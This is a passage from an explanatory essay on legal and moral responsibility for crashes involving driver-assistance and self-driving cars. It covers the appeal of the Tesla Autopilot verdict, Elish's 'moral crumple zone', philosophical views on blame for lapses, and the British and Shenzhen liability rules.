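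The brief's most interesting argument is that liability could discourage companies from offering driver assistance. Tesla supposedly needed these features because it had added Autopilot, and nobody claimed that every car in 2019 needed them. Tesla might therefore have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance at all. If such systems save more lives than they take, a rule that discourages them could kill people. Any safety feature may also embolden a few reckless users while protecting everyone else, and the Chamber would leave these trade-offs to engineers and regulators.

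Tesla's case is strong on automatic braking, where it could cite tests of other manufacturers' cars. Fraser took a similar view in Croydon. He declined to criticise TfL or TOL for lacking technology that was not in widespread use, but blamed them for neglecting lights and signs.

Tesla also had precautions available. Autopilot already limited the car to 45 mph away from highways, so the software could detect, at least roughly, when it was on an unsuitable road. Tesla could have kept Autopilot off after a strikeout, instead of letting the driver restore it by shifting into Park and back, without adding a sensor. The suspensions for repeated inattention that it introduced with its 2023 recall did not require a new sensor either. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, thought these suspensions would probably have barred McGee from Autopilot that day and so prevented the crash. Cadillac had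 also been selling a car since 2017 with a system that monitored the driver by camera and worked only on mapped highways. That does not make those features standard, but an entire industry can lag behind reasonable care, as Judge Learned Hand said of tugs without radios.

The incentives argument is weaker here too. A carmaker that adds a system known to make drivers less attentive creates a risk the car would not otherwise have. It can be asked to guard against that risk without being asked to build a foolproof car.

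The victims' case was weakest on causation. Cummings thought McGee had reached for the phone because he trusted the car to cope, but McGee never said so. She conceded that she could not know whether he would have done the same without Autopilot. People also use phones in ordinary cars, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The jury could reasonably find that the design contributed, but it could not have been certain.

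### What remains at stake on appeal

Punitive damages are an awkward mix of civil and criminal law, because they punish a company without a criminal conviction. Florida allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla's supporters cite *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025, partly because the system met industry standards.

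They also say the sum breaks Florida's limit of three times the compensation. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber would apply it only to Tesla's share. It adds that the US Constitution may permit no more than a one-to-one ratio. The possible results are far apart:

| Result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
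| The verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| One-to-one ratio | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, remove or reduce the punitive damages. If the court removes only the punitive damages, the finding that Tesla shared the fault will stand.

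### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish discusses the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

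The Tempe crash partly fits the idea that the person nearest to an accident becomes a scapegoat. Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian and held back braking without giving a warning, yet the operator was the only person prosecutors charged, although she did have real control over where she looked. The idea is most useful when it prompts people to ask what else went wrong, and less so if it implies that the nearest person is always a scapegoat.

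In its findings on the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. Readers can easily take this as a ranking of blame. NHPR, for example, reported in a story about the operator's conviction that her failure was the "main cause". The NTSB would have lost little by listing the operator's inattention, the software's errors and the missing supervision together as causes, since the crash might not have happened if any one of them had been absent.

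The NTSB can reply that it does not assign blame and that it addressed most of its recommendations in the case to organisations. That is a good answer about what should change, but many more people see a headline about the cause than a list of recommendations.

### Can anyone be blamed for a lapse?

An older philosophical problem underlies these disputes. People normally deserve blame for what they choose to do, but nobody chooses to have a lapse or knows at the time that they are having one.

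George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute inside takes hours to sort out, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Most people would blame her, although she never decided to neglect it. Sher agrees, arguing that a person can be responsible for failing to notice something they should have noticed if the failure arises from the attitudes and dispositions that make them who they are.

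Santiago Amaya and John Doris accept that blame for a slip can be reasonable, but doubt that the slip must reveal anything bad about the person. Someone who loves a dog as much as anyone could may still forget it. Samuel Murray bases responsibility on control instead. He argues that people have a capacity for vigilance, which keeps important goals ready to come to mind when needed, and that they can exercise it without consciously deciding to. Someone who had this capacity and failed to use it may therefore be responsible for the slip.

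Sceptics such as Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman take the stricter view that a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did knowingly. On this view, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel is to blame if he set off knowing that he was exhausted, but not if the drowsiness came without warning.

Even the sceptics in this debate could blame the Tempe operator, who chose to bring out a phone, and McGee, who chose to make a call while driving in Key Largo. The debate matters more in the harder case of a monitor who arrives rested, puts the phone away, and misses a critical signal after watching a screen that showed no faults for 40 minutes.

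On Sher's account, it is hard to see what that miss shows about this particular person, since almost anyone might have done the same. On Murray's account, blame depends largely on whether the monitor was still capable of vigilance, which the organisation affects when it sets the length of the watch. Amaya's view leaves the most room for blaming the monitor, but even that view does not excuse the employer. So the philosophers who think people can be culpable for lapses give little support to the rival view that the monitor alone is responsible for watching.

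The sceptics' test is often easier to apply to organisations. Uber decided to remove the second operator. TOL's managers discussed the missing risk assessment at several meetings, then marked the item "closed" without doing the assessment. People running an organisation can forget things too, but they have minutes, calendars and colleagues to remind them, and months in which to act.

### Laws that assign responsibility in advance

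Courts decide these questions years after the harm, at great expense. Legislators can settle some of them beforehand.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously only if nobody needs to monitor it or the road around it to intervene immediately. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is on, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

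The car may signal the user to take over, and the immunity ends if they fail to do so in time. But the signal must be noticeable and leave them enough time to prepare, and the car must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Some drivers in the tests that Waymo cited took up to 17 seconds to take over, so the time allowed will have to be generous.

British law also keeps the four questions largely separate. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. It also makes it an offence for companies to mislead the regulator about safety or the public about whether a car can drive itself. The government has said it aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

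Under these rules a company cannot tell the regulator that nobody needs to watch the road and then blame the user for not watching. The main gap is partial automation, because a driver whose car still needs supervision gets no immunity, however rarely the car makes a mistake. Someone in McGee's position could therefore still be prosecuted.

Legislators can also shift responsibility away from manufacturers. A Florida bill would have limited manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems and restricted punitive damages, but it died in committee in March 2026.

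China is revising its national traffic law, and a 2026 draft addresses responsibility for automated cars. Shenzhen has had local rules since 2022. If an automated car is at fault in a crash there, the driver is liable for compensation, or the owner or manager if the car has no driver. They can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. This gives victims a clear person to pursue, but it makes the people closest to the car liable first and leaves them to prove the defect, often with data that the manufacturer holds. Electrek reports that the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist.
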